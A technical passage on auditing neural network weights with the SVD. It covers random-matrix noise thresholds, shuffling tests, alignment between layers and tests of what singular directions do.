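Each head needs its own product. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key head, so each query head should be paired with the key head it uses. Many models also use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on the tokens' positions. W_QᵀW_K then gives the exact score only for a token attending to itself. For other distances, the corresponding rotation must be inserted between the two matrices. Rotary embeddings don't affect the value–output product.

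An auditor cannot multiply two layers' matrices in this way if there is an activation function between them. With ReLU, the only remaining freedoms of this kind are reordering the neurons and the rescaling of individual neurons described earlier. The auditor can remove the rescaling freedom by giving each neuron incoming and outgoing weight vectors of equal length.

Normalisation layers create a similar problem. They rescale a layer's input to a standard size, then multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. If g is the vector of gains, the next layer effectively applies W diag(g), so this is the matrix to decompose. If W has 1 and 0.1 on its diagonal and the gains are 0.1 and 1, W appears to have a dominant direction, but W diag(g) has 0.1 in both diagonal entries, so the layer scales both coordinates equally. Some normalisation layers first subtract the average of the coordinates. An auditor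 can include this step by multiplying W diag(g) on the right by I − 11ᵀ/d, where 1 is a column of ones and d is the number of coordinates.

Even with the gains included, a singular value describes the response to an input of length one, and real inputs may hardly vary in that direction. If Σ is the covariance of the layer's inputs, the squared singular values of WΣ^(1/2) are the variances of the layer's output along its main directions. For example, if a layer doubles an input with standard deviation 0.1 and leaves another with standard deviation 1 unchanged, the outputs have standard deviations of 0.2 and 1, so the direction with the smaller singular value contributes more to the output's variance.

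Covariance weighting suits questions about typical behaviour but is poor for finding rare behaviour. If a trigger never occurs in the sample data, the data may have almost no variance along the trigger's direction, and the weighting will then hide it. Correlated inputs can also produce outlying singular values when W is pure noise, so an auditor who uses the weighting should apply it to the random comparison matrices too.

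### The range of pure noise

The Marchenko–Pastur law describes the singular values of large random matrices. As Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution*, state it, the entries must be independent, with mean zero, variance σ² and a finite fourth moment. If the matrix has m rows and n columns, with m no larger than n, its singular values then fill the range from

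σ(√n − √m) to σ(√n + √m).

The range of a random matrix's singular values is called the bulk, and its upper end is the edge. The exact distribution of the entries doesn't matter. For a 1,000-by-1,000 random matrix with entry variance 1/1000, the singular values run from about 0 to 2, and their histogram is a quarter circle.

Suppose training adds a rank-one piece θuvᵀ to this matrix, where u and v have length one. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, worked out what an SVD of the sum finds when the matrix is large. If θ is above 1, the largest singular value is

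θ + 1/θ,

and the squared cosine between each recovered direction and the true one is 1 − 1/θ². If θ is 1 or less, the largest singular value stays at the edge, and the leading singular vectors are nearly perpendicular to u and v. Mathematicians call this abrupt change the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who studied it in covariance matrices in 2005. For other shapes and noise levels, the threshold is σ(mn)^(1/4).

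The table applies these formulas to the 1,000-by-1,000 matrix.

| Planted strength θ | Largest singular value | Cosine with the true direction | Share of squared norm | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | – | – | 250 |
| 0.9 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.08% | 250 |
| 1.1 | 2.01 | 0.42 | 0.12% | 248 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.75 | 0.22% | 213 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.87 | 0.40% | 161 |
| 5 | 5.20 | 0.98 | 2.4% | 38 |

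A planted piece of strength 1.5 produces a clear outlier at 2.17, but it lowers the stable rank only from about 250 to 213 and leaves the effective rank (exponential) at about 805. Anyone who compared only the two ranks would probably conclude that the layer had no low-dimensional structure.

Yet the planted piece has a large effect on the inputs it responds to. For a unit-length input along v, the noise produces an output of length about 1, while the planted piece contributes 1.5. The piece therefore supplies about 69 percent of the output's squared length, despite holding 0.2 percent of the matrix's squared norm. Even a piece of strength 0.9, which produces no outlying singular value, would supply about 45 percent. Measures of the whole matrix's rank can miss a real rank-one component, and the SVD can also fail to reveal one that is too weak to produce an outlier.

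### Detecting a piece and recovering its direction

An outlier just above the noise edge can be real and still have unreliable singular vectors. In *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, Gavish and Donoho (2013) showed that, for square matrices, keeping a piece brings the matrix closer to the true signal when the piece's singular value exceeds 4/√3, about 2.31, in units where the noise edge is 2.

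The piece of strength 1.5 falls between these limits. Keeping it as the SVD finds it gives a squared error of 3.33 relative to the true signal, while discarding it gives 2.25. About 44 percent of the squared length of each recovered vector is noise, so a list of the neurons with the largest entries would be partly random. When a singular value is above 2.31, the cosine between each recovered vector and the true one is at least 0.82.

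*Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) tested the cosine formula at finite size by adding pieces of strength 3 and 2 to random matrices. Even for 100 by 200 matrices, the average squared cosines were within about 0.001 of the predictions. The formula is less reliable close to the threshold. In the example, a piece of strength 1.1 should produce a singular value of 2.01, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in the edge.

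Subtracting the starting weights can lower the threshold considerably. Suppose the example matrix began as pure noise, and training added a piece of strength 0.3 and unstructured updates a tenth as large as the starting noise. The piece is hidden by the noise in the trained weights. In the weight change, the edge falls to 0.2 and the threshold to 0.1, so the piece appears as a singular value of 0.33, with a cosine of 0.94.

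The type of starting matrix matters too. A random orthogonal matrix has all its singular values equal to 1, and Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi showed that adding even a weak planted piece to it moves a singular value away from the rest. A piece of strength 0.5 gives one singular value of 1.28 and another of 0.78. By their formula, the singular vector for the larger value has a cosine of 0.79 with the planted direction. In the Gaussian example, the same piece would not separate any singular value from the rest.

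### A procedure for one matrix and for many

1. Subtract the average entry from the matrix, and record the rank-one piece that this removes.
2. Estimate the noise edge from the median singular value. A few outliers barely move the median, whereas they can greatly increase the overall variance of the entries. Gavish and Donoho's formula for the noise level leads to the multipliers in the table below.
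3. Raise the edge slightly to allow for chance. The largest singular value of a random matrix follows a Tracy–Widom distribution near the edge.
4. Shuffle all the entries at random at least 100 times, and find the largest singular value of each copy. This destroys any shared directions but keeps the exact set of weights. If the trained matrix exceeds all 100 copies, the p-value is 1/101, or about 1 percent.
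5. If there are many matrices, divide the acceptable error rate by their number.

| Longer side divided by shorter side | Noise edge, in medians | Gavish and Donoho's threshold, in medians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.48 | 2.86 |
| 2 | 1.87 | 2.17 |
| 4 | 1.57 | 1.84 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 1.61 |

Nishikawa and colleagues give a formula for the allowance in step 3. If n is the longer side and q is the shorter side divided by the longer one, the squared cut-off is

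σ²n [(1 + √q)² + t n^(−2/3) q^(−1/6) (1 + √q)^(4/3)],

where t is a percentile of the Tracy–Widom distribution. For a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, t is about 0.45, and for 1 percent it is about 2.02. In the 1,000-by-1,000 example, these values raise the cut-off from 2 to 2.003 and 2.013.

A language model with 32 layers has 128 attention matrices, counting the query, key, value and output matrices in each layer. Testing each matrix at the 1 percent level would produce at least one false alarm in about 72 percent of models made of pure noise, assuming the tests are independent. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 1 percent for the whole model, each matrix needs a level of about 0.008 percent. For matrices of the example's size, this raises the cut-off only to about 2.03. Reaching that level by shuffling alone would take nearly 13,000 shuffled copies per matrix, so the formula is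 more practical.

Shuffling can hide weak outliers when a strong one is present. In the example, a planted piece of strength 30 nearly doubles the variance of the entries, so the edge of the shuffled copies' singular values rises to 2.76. A second piece, with a singular value of 2.17, would fail the test. Subtracting the strong piece and shuffling what remains fixes this.

Shuffling can also create false outliers when some rows have larger entries than others. Suppose 100 rows of the example matrix contain noise three times as large as the rest. The singular values of those rows alone reach about 3.95, but shuffling spreads the large entries evenly across the matrix and gives an edge of 2.68. Dozens of singular values would then look significant, although the rows share no direction. This could happen when one attention head has larger weights than its neighbours. Shuffling only within each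 row avoids the error because it preserves the differences in size between rows.

For a product such as W_QᵀW_K, the Marchenko–Pastur edge doesn't apply. The product of two independent random matrices like the one in the example has a largest singular value of about 2.6. The appropriate comparison is the product of separately shuffled copies of the two factors.

### Outliers that survive shuffling

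Some outliers also appear in the shuffled copies. Shuffling preserves only the values of the entries, so these outliers must come from the values and not from their arrangement.

One possible cause is a nonzero average. Adding 0.002 to every entry in the example, only 6 percent of the standard deviation, adds a rank-one piece of strength 2 and produces an outlier at 2.5. This piece may be meaningful, since the brightness classifier from the introduction might rely on one of this kind. Step 1 of the procedure records it so that an auditor can examine it separately.

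*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) explains that a few abnormally large weights can have the same effect. In the example, a single entry of size 1.5 acts as a planted piece of strength 1.5, and shuffling the entries only moves it elsewhere in the matrix. The resulting outlier is not evidence of a direction shared by many neurons, though the large weight may still matter to the model.

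The difference is visible in the entries of the singular vectors. The effective number of nonzero entries, 1/Σuᵢ⁴, is about 3 for the outlier caused by one large weight, even though noise has blurred the vector, and about 330 for a direction spread randomly over 1,000 neurons.

Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting Overfitting in Neural Networks During Long-Horizon Grokking Using Random Matrix Theory*, use outliers in shuffled weights, which they call correlation traps, as a warning sign of overfitting. In grokking, a network first memorises its training data and only much later performs well on new data. Prakash and Martin kept training after this delayed improvement, until test accuracy fell again while training accuracy stayed nearly perfect.

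One of their networks had three layers and learned from 1,000 images of handwritten digits. In a run without weight decay, its first layer had no traps while it was memorising or when its test accuracy peaked, but nine after accuracy declined. The number of traps also rose as accuracy declined in a transformer that learned modular addition and in a GPT-2-style model that learned to combine facts. With weight decay, the digit network had fewer traps and lost less accuracy.

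Prakash and Martin tested the two simple explanations on a late checkpoint of the digit network, where shuffling produced an average of 38.2 traps across all layers. Subtracting each layer's average entry left 36.4, so a nonzero average explained very few of them. Setting the largest weights in each layer to zero, one for each trap in that layer, left 22.8, so a few extreme weights explained only some of the traps. The rest must still depend on the distribution of the weights' values, because shuffling removed everything else.

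Removing traps during further training raised test accuracy from 50.3 to 64.5 percent. Ordinary training for the same period gave 50.8 percent, and removing the largest weights gave 58.9 percent. This is good evidence that the traps as a group harmed that network, but Prakash and Martin also describe individual traps that were useful or had no effect. They found many traps in OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b but didn't test how these affected performance. Counting traps in a large model can help an auditor decide where to look, but on this evidence it can't establish that the model has overfitted.

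### Heavy-tailed spectra

The procedure works best when a few outliers are clearly separated from a random bulk. Many trained layers instead have heavy-tailed spectra, in which the singular values thin out gradually with no gap. *SETOL* (Martin and Hinrichs, 2025) describes well-trained layers whose squared singular values λ follow a power law, with a density proportional to λ^(−α). It associates α near 2 with the best learning.

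A variant of the planted example shows why such spectra make the threshold approximate. Suppose training adds pieces whose strengths are 10 divided by their position in the list: 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on. Nine pieces exceed the threshold of 1, and the weakest three appear at 2.13, 2.05 and 2.01, just above the edge. The tenth piece and those after it are equally real but produce no outliers. If the noise were half as large, 19 pieces would exceed the threshold. The number of outliers therefore depends on the noise level as well as on what the layer has learned.

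Heavy tails also affect the estimate of the noise. If learned structure extends into the middle of the spectrum, it raises the median and makes the cut-off too high. Heavy-tailed entries can instead make the cut-off too low, because they can push the largest singular value of a purely random matrix above the Marchenko–Pastur edge.

The noise model can fit one layer of a network well and another poorly. Berlyand and colleagues show two matrices from one vision transformer. The fitted bulk contained 99.73 percent of the first matrix's spectrum, with a close fit, but only 73 percent of the second's, with a poor fit. If each matrix has 768 singular values, the usual minimum for a model of this type, the first has about two outliers and the second about 207. A count of outliers is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of how well the noise model fits.

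Nishikawa and colleagues chose three small image networks for which a statistical test had rejected heavy tails, and compared two methods of estimating the noise level. In AlexNet trained on ten classes, both methods found 10 or 11 outliers in each of the two large fully connected layers analysed, which is the kind of result the low-rank theory would suggest for a task with ten outputs. The methods agreed less well on the first layer of a simpler network trained on CIFAR-10, where they found 226 and 260 outliers among 1,024 singular values. The singular values fitted the Marchenko–Pastur law less closely for networks trained on CIFAR-10 than for those trained on handwritten digits.

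Large language models can be harder to analyse. Borodin and colleagues tracked the singular values of attention heads as a one-billion-parameter model trained. After 20 billion tokens, the values had begun to form a power-law tail. From 100 billion tokens onwards, they had several narrow peaks and isolated outliers, which neither the Marchenko–Pastur law nor a power law described well. Fully connected layers stayed closer to a power law. Shuffled copies of a fully trained attention head still show what unstructured weights would produce, but the head's own singular values may not divide cleanly into bulk and outliers.

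### Attention outliers in eleven language models

In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) counted outliers in the attention matrices of eleven models. In LLaMA-2-7B, the average query matrix had 1,519 outliers, which held 88 percent of its squared norm. They also reported that value matrices had far fewer outliers in models with grouped-query attention, such as LLaMA-3-8B.

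These counts are probably much too high. Dewage and colleagues estimated the noise variance by dividing the median squared singular value by 1 + γ, where γ is the matrix's longer side divided by its shorter side. With the usual formula for the edge, this puts the cut-off for a square matrix at 1.41 times the median singular value, but noise alone produces singular values up to 2.48 times the median. About 31 percent of the singular values of a purely random square matrix would therefore count as outliers, and they would hold about 72 percent of its squared norm. For a random matrix four times as long as it is wide, about 13 percent would count.

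| Matrix | Number of singular values | Reported outliers | Share reported | Share expected from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, query | 4,096 | 1,519 | 37% | 31% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, value | 4,096 | 1,392 | 34% | 31% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, key | 1,024 | 341 | 33% | 13% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, value | 1,024 | 219 | 21% | 13% |

Much of the drop in the value matrices' counts comes from their smaller size. The share of singular values above the noise level is larger in the LLaMA-3 value matrices than in the LLaMA-2 ones. The counts are therefore weak evidence that value matrices have less structure under grouped-query attention.

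Dewage and colleagues also tested whether the outliers matter by setting all 112,458 of them to zero in Mistral-7B. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 62.7 to 26.9 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy on two tests of everyday reasoning also fell to about chance. But the deleted directions held most of the squared norm of the query, key and output matrices, so removing them would probably cause severe damage whether or not the cut-off separated signal from noise.

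For comparison, they deleted randomly chosen singular values from below the cut-off in other models. In LLaMA-2-7B, deleting as many of these as there were outliers lowered the MMLU score by 12.9 points and the score on HellaSwag, one of the reasoning tests, by 5 points. The comparison matched the number of deleted singular values but not their size, and it used a different model from the outlier test, so it doesn't show how much more an outlier matters than a singular value of similar size below the cut-off.

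In LLaMA-3-8B, deleting 7,013 singular values from below the cut-off in the value matrices, about 219 per layer, reduced MMLU accuracy from 66.0 to 25.4 percent. Accuracy on PIQA, a test of practical reasoning, fell by only 3.3 points. Because the cut-off was too low, the deleted directions lay well inside the range that the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts for noise, yet the model needed them to answer knowledge questions.

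## Measuring whether neighbouring layers line up

An outlier above the noise edge shows that one layer has a strong direction. The linear theory also predicts that if small starting weights produced that direction, the next layer should respond most strongly to it. An auditor can test this with a few lines of code, but the results can be hard to interpret because chance alone produces some high cosines and, in many networks, a layer feeds several others.

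### The procedure

For a layer A that feeds a layer B:

1. Put the weights in the standard form from the last section: multiply any normalisation gains into B and, with ReLU, give each neuron incoming and outgoing weight vectors of equal length. Otherwise a neuron with very large incoming and very small outgoing weights can dominate A's leading output direction and be missing from B's leading input direction.
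2. Decompose both matrices, and compute the absolute cosine between every output direction of A and every input direction of B. With 256 neurons between the layers, this gives a 256-by-256 matrix.
3. Read the diagonal, then the top block (for example the first ten rows and columns), which also shows matches off the diagonal.
4. Where several singular values are close together, treat their directions as one group and compute the subspace overlap. End the group at a clear gap in the singular values.
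5. Shuffle the columns of B at least 100 times and repeat steps 1 to 4 on each copy. Do the same for the initial weights if they are available.

Step 4 can change the conclusion. Suppose A has two equally strong output directions, and B's two input directions lie in the same plane but are turned by 45 degrees. All four cosines between A's directions and B's are 0.71, but the overlap between the planes is 1. If each layer has ten equal singular values, the software returns an arbitrary set of ten vectors for each, so a typical cosine is 0.26 even if the two ten-dimensional spaces are identical.

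Averaging can also hide a match. Yunis and colleagues score each pair of layers by the mean of the first ten diagonal entries. With 768 directions, if one of those ten entries shows a perfect match and the other nine are at chance level, the score is about 0.13, so the individual entries are worth checking too.

Shuffling the columns of B breaks the link between particular neurons but keeps B's singular values. This control is useful because two directions can have a high cosine without matching neuron by neuron. For example, if the entries of both are distributed like the absolute values of normal random numbers, the cosine is about 0.64 even after shuffling. The initial weights provide a second control, because alignment that was present from the start is not evidence of learning. Radhakrishnan and colleagues point out that layers restricted to diagonal matrices are always aligned, even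 on data they can't fit.

### What chance produces

In d dimensions, the absolute cosine between two random directions averages about √(2/(πd)). The average overlap between two random r-dimensional spaces is r/d. The table gives the values to expect from unrelated layers.

| Dimensions | Typical entry | Level that one entry chosen in advance exceeds 1% of the time | Largest entry in the whole matrix | Overlap of the top ten directions |
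|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| 256 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| 768 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.002 |

In 256 dimensions, a cosine of 0.25 between the two leading directions would be strong evidence of alignment, but the same value would be unremarkable as the largest of all 65,536 entries. The ten-entry score varies less than a single entry does. For unrelated layers of this width, it averages 0.05 and exceeds 0.08 only about 1 percent of the time.

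Comparing subspace overlap with chance matters most when the group of directions is large, because the overlap expected by chance grows with the size of the group. Two random 100-dimensional subspaces of a 256-dimensional space have an overlap of 0.39, and the overlap reaches 1 when the group includes every direction.

### When the next layer is not unique

A convolutional layer has one filter for each output channel, and each filter covers a small patch of the input. Yunis and colleagues flatten the weights into a matrix with one row per output channel and one column for each combination of input channel and position in the patch. With 3-by-3 filters, the next layer has nine times as many input dimensions as this layer has outputs. They tried several ways of matching the two and chose the centre position of the next layer's filters, because the edges aligned less well on average. Decomposing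 the whole filter and then cutting out the centre requires rescaling each piece to length one, because a direction spread evenly over nine positions has a centre piece of length ⅓, which would otherwise cap the cosine at 0.33.

In an attention head, the natural pairs are the query and key matrices, whose output directions interact in the attention score, and the value and output matrices. Yunis and colleagues compute these cosines for each head and average them over heads. The result is more informative about training than about what the head does, because the directions of the query and key matrices can change without affecting any attention score.

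Skip connections make it much harder to choose which matrices to compare. Every attention or MLP block in a transformer adds its output to a shared stream, and every later block reads from that stream. A 12-layer transformer has 24 such blocks, which form 276 pairs of an earlier and a later block. Yunis and colleagues ignore the skip connections and compare only consecutive matrices: the attention output with the first MLP matrix, the first MLP matrix with the second, and the second MLP matrix with the next attention layer. Their results therefore don't rule out alignment between blocks further apart.

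### Falling rank without lasting alignment

Yunis and colleagues trained four kinds of network, mostly with settings from earlier work: a VGG-16 image classifier on CIFAR-10, a UNet that generates handwritten digits, an LSTM (a recurrent network) for speech recognition, and a 12-layer transformer language model with about 160 million parameters. In all four, the largest singular values grew disproportionately, and the entropy-based effective rank of nearly every matrix fell during training.

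The layers were not aligned at the start. A weak alignment between the strongest directions appeared soon after training began, then became more diffuse. In the LSTM it was visible around the first epoch (one pass through the data). The researchers found no stronger alignment even though some of their choices favoured it. They used the centre of the convolutional filters and the part of the LSTM's weights with the highest alignment.

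In the transformer, the query–key pairs stood out as bands, which Yunis and colleagues attribute to the lack of an activation function between the two matrices. Chance may explain part of this contrast, because each head has only 64 dimensions. Unrelated query and key matrices would score about 0.10, compared with about 0.03 for pairs that share a 768-dimensional space.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis's doctoral thesis, extends the analysis to Pythia, a family of language models with public training checkpoints. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the MLP matrices examined aligned only in the top direction, and that alignment appeared much later in training in the largest model. The ten-entry score was higher in the larger model, and the increase is probably real, because chance alone would lower the score as the width grows.

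The linear theory has difficulty explaining these results. It predicts that neighbouring layers stay aligned as their weights grow, but here the alignment faded while the rank kept falling, so something else probably lowered the rank. Weight decay and small batches are plausible causes, because the argument by Galanti and colleagues limits each layer's rank separately and doesn't require neighbouring layers to align.

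The lack of alignment is weaker evidence about how the weights started, because with ReLU even tiny starting weights don't guarantee alignment. The thesis tested the effect of starting scale directly in a small fully connected network on CIFAR-10, using six scales from the software's default down to a thousandth of it. Smaller starting weights gave slightly stronger alignment, as the theory predicts, but the effect was much weaker than in linear networks.

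The measurements use the diagonal of the cosine matrix, which can miss a match between groups of nearly equal directions. The thesis shows the full matrix for a fully connected network, where most of the signal was on the diagonal, but this doesn't establish the same for the four larger networks. Measuring subspace overlap would settle whether those networks have matches that the diagonal misses. The thesis also tests three learning rates, but the result is unclear. According to the text, alignment is strongest at the middle rate, but according to a caption, it increases with the rate.

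An auditor therefore can't assume that a layer's strongest output direction feeds the next layer's strongest input direction. The signal may pass through one of the next layer's weaker directions or split among many of them.

### Weight decay and random labels

Yunis and colleagues tested whether weight decay restores the pattern by training VGG with decay of 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and the other three networks with 0, 0.1, 1 and 10. Stronger decay lowered the rank in all four networks, until the largest values made the weights collapse in some of them. Stronger decay also raised the highest alignment, but neighbouring layers became tightly aligned only in the transformer with a decay of 10.

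That is 100 times the transformer's usual decay. At the peak learning rate of 0.0006, it removes 0.6 percent of every weight at each step, so only about 0.2 percent of the initial weights would remain after 1,000 steps, compared with 94 percent under the usual decay. The tight alignment therefore can't be a remnant of the starting weights. It resembles the balance that decay produces in linear networks, although the transformer's MLP matrices have an activation function between them. For ReLU networks, Lee (2026) derives in *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training* that decay aligns neighbouring layers where the neurons between them switch on and off together.

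Alignment also depends on whether the labels are related to the inputs. Yunis and colleagues trained a four-layer fully connected network on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with random ones. Both runs used 300 epochs, a constant learning rate of 0.001 and no weight decay, and both reached zero training error. With true labels, the middle layers had low rank and stayed aligned. Their rank was much higher when the labels were random, and they aligned early but lost that alignment later in training.

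This is the clearest evidence that alignment can persist without weight decay and despite activation functions. It also contrasts a network that learned shared structure with one that could only memorise. In the thesis, the same comparison on VGG and the LSTM showed similar but weaker differences, though the LSTM was too small to memorise all the random labels.

An auditor still can't use fading alignment as a test for memorisation. Alignment also faded in the four larger networks, which were trained on real data and performed well. The comparison works because the two runs differ only in their labels, and an auditor rarely has a matching second model to compare against.

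### Residual blocks that share directions

Comparing whole blocks avoids having to choose which individual weight matrices to compare. A block's Jacobian at a given input is the matrix that describes how a small change to that input changes the block's output. If J is the Jacobian without the skip connection, the Jacobian with it is I + J.

In *Residual Alignment*, Li and Papyan (2024) compared these Jacobians in residual image classifiers. They took the leading output directions U and input directions V of one block and calculated UᵀJ′V for the Jacobian J′ of another. If the two blocks share their directions, the result is diagonal. Trained networks showed this pattern for almost every pair of blocks, including distant ones, but untrained networks did not.

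The shared directions spanned a space with no more dimensions than there were classes. In a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, the top ten singular values of each Jacobian were clearly larger than the next ten. When Li and Papyan trained networks on four, six, eight, ten and 100 classes, the dimension of the shared space grew with the number of classes.

Li and Papyan attribute the alignment to a penalty on the size of the Jacobians, not to small starting weights. Suppose two blocks each amplify one direction by adding half of the signal along it. If both amplify the direction that the classifier reads, the signal grows by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. If the second amplifies a perpendicular direction, the useful signal grows only by a factor of 1.5, although the Jacobians are the same size. The penalty therefore favours blocks that share directions. For two classes, Li and Papyan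 proved that a simplified model, in which training can choose the Jacobians freely, has an optimal solution with rank-one, aligned Jacobians. Their experiments used strong weight decay of 0.01 to 0.1, and they report that large decay strengthened the effect.

Removing the skip connections from a network of eight blocks eliminated the alignment. This shows that skip connections matter for directions shared by all blocks, but it doesn't test the linear theory, which predicts that without skip connections, one block's output direction matches the next block's input direction. These directions can change from block to block, and if they do, UᵀJ′V would be close to zero even for perfectly aligned neighbours.

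*Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, by Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), extends the method to more than 30 language models. The Jacobians of different blocks shared their leading directions in trained models but not in untrained ones. In Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, this coupling grew throughout training and became strongest between adjacent blocks. Across models, average coupling correlated closely with benchmark scores (R² of 0.8).

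The coupling score needs its own chance level because it can be high even for unrelated blocks. It is 1 minus the size of the difference between UᵀJ′V and the diagonal matrix of J′'s top K singular values, with that size usually divided by the sum of those values. For unrelated blocks, UᵀJ′V is close to zero, so if the K singular values are equal, the score is about 1 − 1/√K, which is 0.68 for K = 10 and 0.95 for K = 400. A high score may therefore partly reflect evenly spread singular values, so an auditor should also compute it for shuffled directions. The absence of a diagonal pattern in untrained models is more direct evidence than the score.

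Blocks can have coupled Jacobians even when their individual weight matrices are poorly aligned, because a Jacobian captures the combined effect of all of a block's matrices and the activations and attention that a particular input produces. Jacobians are therefore better for finding directions that many blocks use. However, they describe only the inputs tested, so they can miss behaviour that those inputs don't trigger.

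### Singular vectors made of class means

For some classifiers, theory predicts the singular vectors themselves. Garrod and Keating (2026), in *Unifying Low Dimensional Spectra in Deep Learning*, start from deep neural collapse, in which several of a network's later layers map every example of a class to nearly the same point. Let m_c be the average activation for class c entering a layer, and m_c′ the average leaving it, both scaled to length one. With K classes, the predicted weight matrix is

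W = s(m₁′m₁ᵀ + m₂′m₂ᵀ + … + m_K′m_Kᵀ),

where s is a single strength. The averages of different classes are perpendicular, so this is already an SVD. The layer has rank K, its input directions are the class means it receives, and its output directions are the class means it produces. The next layer receives those same means, so the neighbours share a K-dimensional space.

All K singular values are equal, so individual cosines are misleading here. The typical diagonal entry would be about 0.26 with ten classes and about 0.08 with 100, even though the overlap is 1. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so this could explain part of the weak alignment in VGG, but the diagonal alone isn't enough to tell.

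The theorem describes the best possible solution for equally common classes, squared error and moderate weight decay, when the layers are at least as wide as the number of classes. It treats the activations entering the collapsed layers as free variables, which assumes that the earlier layers can produce whatever activations are needed. The formula also holds for ReLU networks if the activations it predicts are non-negative, because ReLU then leaves them unchanged. But Garrod and Keating note that these collapsed solutions are not the best possible with ReLU, even though training often finds them.

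Their main experiments on MNIST digits test the class means indirectly, through the curvature of the loss. Products of the class means entering and leaving a layer quickly became close to eigenvectors of the layer's Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to its weights. The match was noisier with ReLU and standard weight decay. *Representation Alignment in Neural Networks* (Imani, Hu and White, 2021) found a related pattern in activations. Their top singular vectors aligned with the training targets, more so in layers closer to the output. The last few layers of a classifier are therefore the best place to look for class means. The theorem doesn't cover language models whose vocabulary is larger than their width.

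An auditor with labelled data can test the prediction by measuring how much of a layer's squared norm connects the space of incoming class means to the space of outgoing class means. For ten classes and a random 256-by-256 matrix, the expected share is (10/256)², or about 0.15 percent. A share near 100 percent would mean that the layer's strong directions mostly reflect the labels. Any outlier outside those spaces would then be worth examining, because the class means don't account for it.

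## Testing what a singular direction does and what it means

A singular direction can stand out from the noise and align with the next layer without affecting any of the model's answers. For an input x, the piece σuvᵀ adds σ(v·x)u to the layer's output, so even a piece with a large σ has little effect if real inputs have only a small component along v. Finding out what a direction does therefore requires experiments on the running model.

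### Five tests

1. Remove the direction by replacing W with W − σuvᵀ. Measure the change in loss on ordinary text and on tasks chosen beforehand. Then repeat the test with the piece's average output left in place. If the harm disappears, the model needed only a constant shift from this piece.
2. Keep only the k strongest pieces, and increase k until performance on each task returns. If a task recovers only at k = 500, a list of the top ten directions can't explain it.
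3. Repeat the removal with random directions of equal strength, to see how much damage any change of that size would do.
4. Project real activations on v. Compare v·x between inputs with and without the supposed feature, because the highest-scoring examples alone can suggest a pattern that the rest don't follow.
5. Read the direction through the vocabulary, as described below, to get a first guess at its meaning.

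Equal strength in test 3 should mean an equal effect on the layer's output. Subtracting σabᵀ, where a and b are random unit vectors, changes the weights by the same amount as removing the singular direction. But in a layer with 768 inputs, b captures on average only 1/768 of an input's squared length, and v may capture far more. Scaling the random piece until it changes the output by the same amount on average makes the comparison fairer.

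Removal can also make an unused direction look important. Suppose a layer multiplies its two inputs by the identity matrix, and the next layer uses only the second coordinate of the result, which is 0 for the input (1, 0). Both singular values are 1, so the software may return the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Removing the piece along (1, 1)/√2 changes the output from (1, 0) to (½, −½), and the next layer now receives −½. The two pieces had cancelled in the second coordinate, so removing one left the other's contribution. Removing both correctly shows that the layer had no effect on the next one. Tests should therefore remove directions with similar singular values as a group as well as one at a time.

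The opposite error occurs when several layers do the same job, because removing a direction from one of them may change little. Amplifying a direction avoids this problem but shows only that the direction can change the output, and the model may not normally use it that way.

### Reading a direction through the vocabulary

A language model scores each token by multiplying its final activation by an output matrix with one row per token. Multiplying an output direction u by the same matrix gives a list of the tokens that the piece makes more or less likely. Both ends of the list matter, because the piece raises the scores of tokens at one end when v·x is positive and at the other end when it is negative.

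Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, credit Millidge and Black with showing in 2022 that singular vectors of a transformer's MLP and attention matrices often give recognisable groups of tokens, and that people can edit these directions. SVD was already in use on image networks, where *The SVD of Convolutional Weights* (2022) applied it to convolutional and fully connected layers.

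In response to the claim, Davis Brown reported that the top singular direction in image networks was systematically less interpretable than the others. In a VGG-16 classifier trained on ImageNet, it tended to represent something like fur or hair, which many classes share. The top direction may therefore be a poor place to look for a specific concept.

Word lists can be confusing when singular values are nearly equal, because the SVD then mixes the directions arbitrarily. A readable list also doesn't prove that the model processes words in a sophisticated way. An SVD of a table of how often words occur in documents also groups related words, so the model may only have learned which words tend to appear together.

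A direction's word list is also less reliable evidence of its effect in earlier layers, because later layers can transform what the direction adds. Manvi and Tajreen measured this in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 layers. They added 2u to the model's activations and compared the change in token scores with the scores predicted from u alone. For directions from the MLP output matrices, the average rank correlation was close to zero in the first six layers (between −0.03 and 0.07). It mostly ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 after that, and reached 0.91 in the last layer.

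*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) applies a related method to a different matrix. For models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, it builds a linear map that reproduces the model's computation on one input, then decodes the map's singular vectors into tokens. The map accounts for all the layers but applies only to that input.

### When an attention head's directions match features

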